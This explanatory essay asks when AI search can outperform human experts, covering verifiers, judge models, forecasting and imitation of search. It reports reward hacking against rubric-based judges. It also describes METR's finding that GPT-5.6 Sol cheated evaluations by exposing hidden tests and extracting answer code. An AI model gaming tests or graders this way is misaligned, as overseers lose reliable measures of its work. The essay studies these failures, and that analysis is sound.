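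A problem can still be very hard when each attempt is quick to check. For example, a salesman may want the shortest round trip through a number of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible trips, and a program that measures a thousand per second gets through them in three minutes. With 20 cities it would need almost two million years, although measuring one trip takes hardly any longer.

Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Step-by-Step Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, prove a general limit for such problems. If the best solution could equally well be any of $N$ candidates, and the search has gained $I$ bits of information about which one it is, then

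$$P(\text{success}) \le \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 N}$$

To succeed half the time, a search needs at least 8 bits of information for 10 cities and at least 27 bits for 20. The information needed grows only about three and a half times, while the number of possible trips grows more than 300 billion times. Trying trips one at a time gains almost no information per step, so a good method has to rule out huge numbers of them at once. As problems grow, it won't be enough for each attempt to take little compute. The search also has to gain more information from each one.

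### Successors to AlphaEvolve

Other groups have reproduced the approach, so it doesn't depend on one company's system. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve, lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source successors. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

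New records continue to appear on problems where a program can check the answer. Báo Gia Lai's *AlphaEvolve của Google DeepMind vừa phá 5 kỷ lục về số Ramsey* reports that AlphaEvolve raised the lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers by one each. A Ramsey number is the smallest group size at which some pattern of mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers must appear, and mathematicians have struggled for decades to find even small ones.

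Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (August 2026) describes an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that improved a 2011 record for fitting 27 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The new sum is only 0.023% larger. This is the company's own account, but a short program can check the coordinates in a fraction of a second.

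### Forecasting

Forecasting has a clear test of success, but the result may take months. Developers can't reward a good forecast of a November election until November. They can avoid the wait by using past events. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers give their systems a snapshot of the information available before an event, change the instructions or data, and see how the forecast would have changed. They can run the same question many times because the system, unlike a person who has learned the outcome, keeps no memory of earlier runs.

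The main weakness of practicing on past events is that a language model may have read about the outcome in pretraining, and then it seems to predict what it actually remembers. Restricting the documents it can search doesn't remove what is already in its parameters. Questions about events that haven't happened yet are still the fairest test. Developers can also avoid the problem by using only past events later than the model's training data, but that leaves them with fewer practice questions.

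The forecasting platform Metaculus runs such tests against the Pros, a team of its best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of leading bots relative to the Pros. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
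| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was much too small to show which side was better. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could easily be six points in either direction. Four of the ten individual Pros still ranked above every bot. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass the Pros by mid-2027, so the bots have caught up at least as fast as Metaculus expected.

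Other contests in 2026 had similar results. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. (He works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems.) In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. With hundreds of entrants, the winner of a single cup probably owes something to luck, but it is harder to explain by luck why AIs took three of the top five places.

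It is unclear whether AI forecasting ability will now level off near that of the best people. Two close seasons are too few to establish a plateau. Even if one appeared, it might reflect the limit of the task, since nobody can foresee every event and the best people may already be near that limit on some questions. Performance also varies by type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test in which AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts its author spoke to thought AIs were still behind the best people on such questions.

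Forecasting is consistent with Buckman's condition, because replaying past events is a kind of simulation. It also suggests that the condition applies to more domains than it first appears to, since a domain where new results come slowly can still have many past results to replay. But replay may not be the main cause of the improvement in forecasting. The Hindustan Times report attributes much of that improvement to larger general-purpose language models, with the specialist companies' methods adding to it.

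### The disputed enzyme discovery

In biology, searching a database takes little effort, but finding out what a molecule does usually takes an experiment. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents based on Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes, and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

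Most of the agents' work was search. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 and narrowed these to the 20 most promising, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for one of the enzymes. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

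People chose the subject, asked for interesting new examples, and carried out the laboratory experiments. The enzyme was known from earlier research, so Anthropic's claim is about the repeating pattern and its connection with the enzyme. Nobody has yet established what the system does or shown that it can edit genes. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary.

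Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared key findings with Claude while using it for work, and that he worries Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. No public evidence shows that Anthropic used his work.

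If Anthropic's account is right, the agents independently found in 21 hours a pattern that a specialist team had also found. That would be strong evidence of speed but much weaker evidence that machines surpass experts in biology, because the experts found the pattern first. If information from Mestre reached the model, even the evidence of speed would be doubtful. The 21 hours also aren't directly comparable to his team's four years, because the team did more than search a database.

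The laboratory experiments, which are the slow part of the work, are still to come. An agent can examine thousands of genes in the time a laboratory takes to test one idea. Reading databases faster won't shorten the experiments, but automation might. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Anthropic is studying in its own laboratory whether AI can control lab robots with little human involvement. Robots could reduce the labour in each experiment and run through the night, but they wouldn't make cells grow faster.

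Work on AI-designed viruses faces a similar limit. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The viruses overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural template virus. CAS, a chemistry information service, notes that building and screening the designs is now a bigger obstacle than computing them.

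Live in the Future puts the success rate of the designs at 5.6%. At $3,000 per genome, one working virus therefore takes about 18 attempts and costs about $54,000. If the success rate were 50 times lower, it would take about 900 attempts and $2.7 million. A better model saves a lot of money here by reducing the number of attempts, even though each attempt costs the same. For a virus with a genome about 30 times as long, the same site estimates $84,000 to $170,000 per attempt, or $1.5 to $3 million per working virus, assuming the success rate doesn't fall.

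### Can a learned simulator make attempts cheap?

The main reply to Buckman is that even where real attempts are slow or expensive, a search can test many options quickly if a neural network learns to predict the results of real attempts. A network trained on thousands of laboratory results could score a new design in a fraction of a second. MuZero's learned model of chess and Go is a successful example.

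The objection is that search favors designs the simulator overrates. Suppose the designs' true quality and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the search picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 designs, that design will score about 4.6 on average, but its true quality will average only about 2.3. Half of the apparent gain is error, because designs the simulator overrates are more likely to score highest.

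More search still helps. With a million designs, the winner's true quality rises to about 3.4. A perfect simulator would have reached 3.2 with 1,000 designs, so in this example, simulating a thousand times as many designs roughly makes up for the simulator's errors.

But more search can make the outcome worse if the simulator occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose one design in 100,000 triggers a fault that gives it a score of 20, although its true quality is average. A search through 1,000 designs has only a 1% chance of including such a design. A search through a million will almost certainly include one and choose it, so the true quality of its result falls from 3.4 to about zero.

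So the reply works where the simulator's errors are small, or where real tests catch the large ones. A searcher can test the 20 best designs in the laboratory, discard those that fail, and train the simulator on the failures before searching again. MuZero's training games gave it this kind of correction, and Google could check its new scheduling rule on live machines. But real attempts in chess and in a data centre take little time or money, so many can be made. If each correction takes a month and costs $100,000, the simulator will stay wrong for much longer.

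A learned simulator also needs real results to learn from, and these are scarcest in the domains where it would help most. It is likely to work best for designs close to ones already tested. Its predictions are least reliable for designs far beyond what experts have tried, but a search has to explore those designs to surpass the experts. Learned simulators can probably reduce the number of real attempts by a large factor in many fields, but each remaining attempt still takes as long as before.

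## When success can be checked and when it must be judged

Buckman's other condition is a clear test of success. A verifier provides one, but most work has no verifier, so developers have to rely on something looser. The main kinds of success signal, from the most exact to the loosest, are:

| Signal | How it works | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules | The formal statement differs from the question people meant to ask |
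| Program tests | A program passes if it gives the expected results on chosen inputs | The tests miss an error, or demand a detail that nobody asked for |
| Numerical score | An instrument or program measures something, such as speed | The number improves while the thing it stands for does not |
| Rubric | A judge model or a person ticks off a list of criteria | An answer meets the criteria but is bad in a way the list leaves out |
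| Judge model | A model gives an overall score or picks the better of two answers | The model favours a habit of style, such as length |
| Human opinion | A person does the same | People disagree with each other, and a confident answer can mislead them |

The order reflects how open each verdict is to dispute. A signal that is more open to dispute may still capture more of what people want. A timer measures a program's speed exactly but can't show whether anyone can maintain the code, while an experienced engineer can judge both, though less exactly.

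### Why checking is often easier than solving

There are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ ways to fill 50 empty cells in a sudoku, but checking a finished grid means looking at only 27 rows, columns and boxes. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a 2025 essay, argues that this kind of gap determines what AI will learn. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

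- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution
- solutions can be ranked, and not only passed or failed

Wei's main evidence is that most of the benchmarks people have proposed are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so we can infer little about how AI would have done on them.

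Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Wei points out that verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Anyone can propose a new diet in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. A definite answer doesn't always make checking easy. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner gives the example of a proposed route for making a chemical, which either works or doesn't, but someone has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that must meet several formal constraints has no single right answer, yet the constraints are easy to check.

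Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, a program can instantly grade an answer to a competition problem, and with good tests it can grade code that would be tedious to read. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that come with a way to check answers, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as a known answer. Only the first kind can be used to reward a model for solving something nobody has solved.

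### Selecting the best score also selects mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge model's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A judge's score combines the quality of an attempt with bias and noise. Bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length or a confident tone. Noise varies from one grading to the next. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many attempts selects for all three.

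Suppose a model writes essays and a judge scores them out of 10. One essay in ten is good, and the judge correctly gives it an 8. Nearly all the others are mediocre and correctly get a 5. But one essay in 1,000 happens to use a trick that makes the judge give it a 10, although its true quality is a 2. The model writes a number of essays and submits the one with the highest score.

| Essays written | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
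|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.3 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Up to about 30 essays, more search helps because it makes a good essay more likely. After that, it mainly makes the trick more likely, and with 1,000 essays the result is worse than a single unselected attempt. The score rises throughout, so someone who saw only the scores would think the search was still working. As in the earlier example of a learned simulator, the damage comes from a few bad answers that can score higher than any good one.

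Reinforcement learning can make this worse by making the trick more common. If the trick occurs once in 1,000 attempts, it appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16, but it gets the highest score in those groups, so training reinforces it. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training against a learned reward eventually lowered the score from a more trusted reward model, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

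### Tests that reject right answers

Program tests come second in the table, but they can still be badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a solution passes only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Experienced engineers screened the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or description.

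In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't include. For example, one problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

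There are about 82 flawed problems, 16% of the whole benchmark. If they can't be solved without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this apparent plateau was at least partly due to the grader's inaccuracy. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it recalled the software's release notes in its reasoning. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions.

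The flaws probably don't explain why R1 gained so little on this benchmark, because its score of 49.2% was far below 84%.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Not all of these solutions are wrong, since a maintainer may reject working code because it is badly written. But training a model only to pass the tests doesn't penalize flaws that maintainers object to and the tests miss.

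### A model that exploits the test

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

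In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they score attempts where the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400). If they count as successes, it is more than 270 hours.

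Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overrates it, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR can also apply its rule only to cheating that it detects.

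### Training with rubrics and judge models

Where no verifier exists, developers can use a looser signal as the reward. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a judge model to compare pairs of texts, then uses those comparisons to train a creative-writing model. *RLPR* (2025) rewards a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer. This works in many subjects but still requires someone to know an answer.

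A rubric breaks quality down into criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own list of criteria. A judge model marked the criteria it thought an answer met, and the reward was their weighted share of the total. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then graded the answers against the same criteria, but its grades did not affect training.

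With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge newly marked as met early in training, and 65% at the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

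About a third of the wrongly awarded ticks went to answers that met only some parts of a criterion with several parts. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistake occurred in almost the same proportions.

A better judge also can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges shown only the answers preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger effect in medical consultations. Training raised coverage of the rubric's criteria by five points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Judge models made these comparisons too, so doctors might disagree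 with some verdicts. But without the rubric, judges from two model families preferred the untrained model, one of them in nearly every pair.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some of the rubric's criteria at random at each training step and compares the training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps to detect hacking. *RubricArmor* tries to repair the rubric before training begins. Both could delay the point at which more training makes the answers worse, but neither turns a rubric into a verifier.

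### Can more checking make a judge reliable?

Ross Taylor, who led reasoning research at Meta AI, said in Barber's survey that he expected checking to depend on computation too, with longer checks giving a more accurate signal. He then asked "how do you verify the verifiers" and tentatively answered that many agents would check each other's work, much as researchers do, though he wasn't sure models were capable enough yet.

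Averaging repeated gradings reduces random error but not bias. If a judge's score varies by about 1 point from one grading to the next, the average of nine gradings varies by only about a third of a point. But if the judge gives long answers 2 extra points, the average still includes those 2 points. Similarly, using several judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of bad answers, all three will accept the same bad answer only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if their mistakes are identical. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar mix of mistakes in their weak and strong judges, which suggests that judge models' errors are far from independent.

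Gwern Branwen's hope for cheap verifiers and judge models rested partly on help from strong general-purpose models for coding and mathematics. The medical experiments suggest a trade-off between a judge's cost and its reliability. The stronger judge costs much more to run than the weak one, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as one reason developers often settle for weak judges. But a judge doesn't have to be able to do the work itself. Toner says she is a terrible designer but can tell a good logo from an amateur one. A judge is therefore limited by the best work it can recognise, which may be well above anything it could produce. It may still give low marks to work that is better in a way it doesn't recognise.

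Rafael Harth is more pessimistic. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he argues that language models are now superhuman at generating thoughts but have no specialised mechanism for assessing them. Models such as R1 make up for this by checking a conclusion and trying again if it is wrong. That works for a puzzle about numbered cards, because the answer is easy to test. Harth expects much slower progress on inventing new concepts and on reasoning that is hard to verify, such as choosing a research direction. He admits that he hasn't fully justified the distinction between generating and assessing thoughts, and he leaves open whether models could learn to assess their thoughts without a special mechanism.

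### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

If skill learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else, the quality of judges would matter much less. Taylor thought it would carry over once models became good verifiers across domains. Another respondent, Xeophon, observed that R1 writes better stories than the model it was built on. Toner guesses that developers will find automatic checks for only a small share of useful tasks, but that the resulting skill will carry over enough for small, hand-made sets of examples to suffice for the others.

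Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained one copy on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with a verifier, and another on 5,000 open-ended chat requests with a reward model (a kind of judge model that learns from people's preferences). The training was otherwise the same.

| Model | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | Arena-Hard (conversation) |
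|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training raised the programming score by 24 points, although the problems included almost no programming. It also improved conversation, achieving 45% of the gain that chat training produced on one test and 71% on the other. Some of this improvement may have come from a raw language model learning to answer requests at all. The gains in conversation then levelled off, and another group's model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, did no better.

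Chat training with no reference answers did nearly as well in mathematics as training with the verifier. The verifier had a clear advantage only on AIME, the hardest of these tests, and even there it was small. Much smaller reward models also worked about as well on Arena-Hard, which supports Gwern's hope for judges that need little compute.

The experiment measured how a small model improves from a low starting point, and another language model graded the conversations. The results are good evidence that some skill carries over, but weak evidence about whether mathematics training could make a model better than experts in law or medicine.

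### Persuasion

Persuasion has no correct answer, but a researcher can measure whether it worked. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chat by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

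The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and, in a later study, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. People could also give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it (a difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). If one message counts as a step, this resembles Buckman's claim that a machine gets ahead by taking more steps, not by improving more per step. But the study tested existing models instructed to provide information, and didn't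 involve a search over thousands of persuasion attempts. It therefore shows that a machine can pass experts in such a domain, but not that search got it there.

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. Rewarding a model for changing opinions would therefore probably train it to make more claims, whether or not they were true. The size of the effect also depends on when it is measured. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

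### Research judged by the people who asked the question

Even experts often disagree about whether a piece of AI research has succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Companies can also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

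Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave AI agents the central questions from two unpublished papers and asked an author of each paper to grade the attempt at its question. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing for experiments.

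Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired broken machines and run hundreds of experiments without help. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

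The agents also had judge models to review their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents added caveats when they should have started again. This partly supports Harth, because the models could spot faults but were poor at deciding which ones mattered and what to do about them. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviewer might be good enough to train better research agents, but they can't tell whether it recognises quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

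Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model.

Agents have done much better in the same field when a program scores their work. Kirgis and colleagues list a project in which agents beat a human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. The contrast fits Buckman's condition, but the open questions also required longer plans and more new ideas. Giving agents the same two questions with a trustworthy score for each draft would separate these explanations, but nobody has such a score.

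## Can a model that learns an expert's search do better per step?

Buckman's remaining claim is that, where attempts are slow or success is hard to define, a machine's gain per step can't exceed the expert's. Improvement per hour is the rate of search, $r$, times the gain per step, $g$. If an engineer trying to speed up a program completes four experiments an hour and each saves half a second of running time on average, the program gets two seconds faster every hour. A machine that could run 400 experiments an hour would overtake her even if each saved only a hundredth of a second. If its experiments took as long as hers, it would also complete four an hour and would have to save more than half a second with each. So $g$ matters most where nobody can raise $r$. Because $g$ tends to shrink as the easy improvements run out, a fair comparison has to start the engineer and the machine from the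 same program.

### Two readings of a short remark

Buckman didn't explain why $g$ should stop at the expert's level. There are at least two possible reasons, but both are interpretations of a very brief remark.

One limit is that a machine learns how to search by copying experts, so it makes only as much progress per step as they do. A model trained on a chemist's notebooks would choose the next reaction only as well as the chemist does.

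The other limit is on learning. When only real trials provide evidence, a model learns no more from each one than an expert does. After 50 new reactions, for example, it would know no more about the problem than a chemist who had run the same 50.

A machine could exceed the copying limit and still face the learning limit. For example, a model that has practised on a million reactions might choose reactions better than the chemist, but learn much less from each one than the chemist does.

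### Copying moves and copying a search

The usual way to imitate an expert is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's action directly from the situation, without any record of how the expert chose it. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, trained networks to imitate the expert's search as well as the action.

Their simplest test was a maze, with a program as the expert. The program spreads outwards from the starting square, one layer of squares at a time, until it reaches the goal. It then traces the route back to find the best first move. Yang and colleagues saved a snapshot of the explored squares after each layer. If $s$ is the maze, $x_0$ to $x_L$ are the snapshots and $a$ is the move, the network learns the probability

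$$p(a,\mathbf{x}\mid s) = p(a\mid \mathbf{x},s)\,\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell\mid x_{<\ell},s)\; p(x_0\mid s)$$

The product covers every stage of the search, because the network predicts each snapshot from the earlier ones and then predicts the move from all of them. Behavioural cloning keeps only $p(a \mid s)$. In the maze, each snapshot depends only on the one before it, so a single network can run the whole search by repeating the same step.

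On mazes with new layouts, the network that had copied the search always reached the goal. The network that had copied only the moves solved nearly all of its training mazes but never reached the goal in the larger new ones (32 by 32 squares), so it had evidently memorised routes. Yang and colleagues also tried a network that predicted the snapshots as a side task but did not use them to choose its move. This helped in smaller mazes but failed in the larger ones, so the benefit comes from basing the move on the search.

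Copying the program's search made the network far more useful in new mazes but didn't improve the search itself. The network examines the same squares as the program, spreading through the maze layer by layer, so it gains the same amount per step, as the copying limit predicts.

A copy can still outperform the search it learned from when conditions change. Yang and colleagues trained another network on plans that a tree search had produced in small video games, then tested both in versions of the games that sometimes repeated the player's last action at random. The network scored higher than the tree search, which handled the randomness poorly without extensive tuning. But the network had learned to copy only the finished plan, not the whole search, so the result doesn't show that the copy searches better.

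Copying a search also requires a record of it. A program can save one automatically, although someone has to decide what to save. Human experts mostly publish the solution and leave out the failed attempts. Yang and colleagues suggest asking experts to explain their thinking, but that would capture only what they can put into words.

### A search that a language model could not copy

A language model that copies a search has to carry it out in writing, and it can fail at this even when the record it learned from is complete. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) studied nine kinds of puzzle from a public competition. He wrote programs to solve the puzzles and describe their steps in words, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model called Nemotron on the descriptions. On four kinds that need only arithmetic or looking things up, the model was right at least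 99% of the time.

The hardest kind of puzzle was the cryptarithm. Each one shows a few equations in which symbols replace the digits. The solver has to work out which digit each symbol stands for, which operation each equation uses, and whether the numbers are written backwards, then solve a new equation. No single equation is enough to determine the digits, so Patel's program assigns them provisionally, checks them against all the equations, and backtracks when they conflict. It solved 71% of the puzzles, and about 26% were ambiguous. Patel tried eleven ways of putting this search into words, and the trained models solved between 1% and 7%.

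Patel checked 7,566 lines of the model's reasoning and found the arithmetic correct on 97% to 100% of them, depending on the type of line. But the conclusion followed from the numbers on the same line only 16% to 57% of the time. In one case, the model wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the digit it was looking for, then concluded that nothing matched and ruled out the correct operation. Patel's explanation is that phrases such as "none matches" were always true in the training text, so the model learned where they usually appear without learning to check whether they are true.

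The model also lost track of its search. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) lists what a backtracking program has to record: the choices made so far, the values still possible for each unknown, and the alternatives already tried. With one of Patel's designs, the model returned to an attempt it had already made in 69% of its searches.

Patel then gave the model part of the answer. It solved 3% of the puzzles with no digits revealed, 2 of 42 with half revealed, and 24 of 42 with all revealed. Knowing all the digits removes most of the search, so the jump shows that searching was the main obstacle. Revealing half the digits should have made the search much shorter, which would have helped even a model that searched poorly. This model barely improved, so it probably wasn't searching at all.

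Reinforcement learning didn't help either. The average reward on realistic cryptarithms was at most 0.4%, so nearly every group of attempts contained only failures, and the model had almost nothing to learn from.

The title overstates the evidence. Patel worked alone, used one set of puzzles, and trained each version of the model only once. Three other models with 3 to 21 billion parameters did no better after the same training, so the result is probably not a quirk of Nemotron. But Patel tested larger models only by prompting them, on 20 puzzles each, and the competition allowed at most 7,680 tokens per answer, fewer than R1 used on an average competition problem. One of the larger models ran out of tokens on every puzzle, so a reasoning model with a higher token limit might do better.

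*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compares models that learned to backtrack from written searches with models trained to write solutions directly. The backtracking model did better at Sudoku. At CountDown, where the player combines four numbers to reach a target, the direct model did better when it could make several attempts. The paper's explanation is that a CountDown solution takes only three choices, so fresh attempts work well, while Sudoku takes long stretches of trial and error.

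The competition's winning team avoided the search. It worked out the possible solutions for 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols in advance and had its model memorise the list. In its written reasoning, the model then only had to check a few candidates against the other equations. This works for puzzles with a limited number of patterns, but a research problem has no such list.

### How a learner can improve on the search it copied

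Patel had more success when the model learned from its own searches. In another of the nine puzzles, the solver has to find the rule that turns one string of eight bits into another. Models trained on his hand-written explanations solved 5% to 6%. He then took a model that solved 53% and trained it on the searches that had led it to correct answers. After two rounds it solved 68%. The share of answers that ran out of space fell from 18.6% to 0.2%.

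Song, Lanka and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search via Retrospective Imitation*, go a step further and edit the learner's searches before training on them. Their method runs as follows:

1. The policy learns from records of an expert's search on small problems.
2. It searches new problems by itself until it finds a solution, usually after several dead ends.
3. A program follows the path back from the solution to the start, which leaves out the dead ends.
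4. The policy trains on the shortened path and repeats the process, then moves on to slightly larger problems.

After the first step, the program doesn't need an expert, because it only has to recognise a solution and remember how the search reached it. Once it has solved a problem, it can find a shorter route than the one it took. Training on that route makes it less likely to repeat the same mistakes on the next problem.

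Song and colleagues also work out how much fewer mistakes are worth. Suppose the solution is $N$ moves away, and each move takes the searcher one step closer with probability $1-\epsilon$ or one step further away with probability $\epsilon$. On average, a move makes $1-2\epsilon$ steps of progress, so the expected number of moves is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{N}{1-2\epsilon}$$

A searcher 10 moves from a solution needs 50 moves on average if its error rate is 40%, about 17 if it is 20%, and 12.5 if it is 10%. The formula holds only for error rates below one half.

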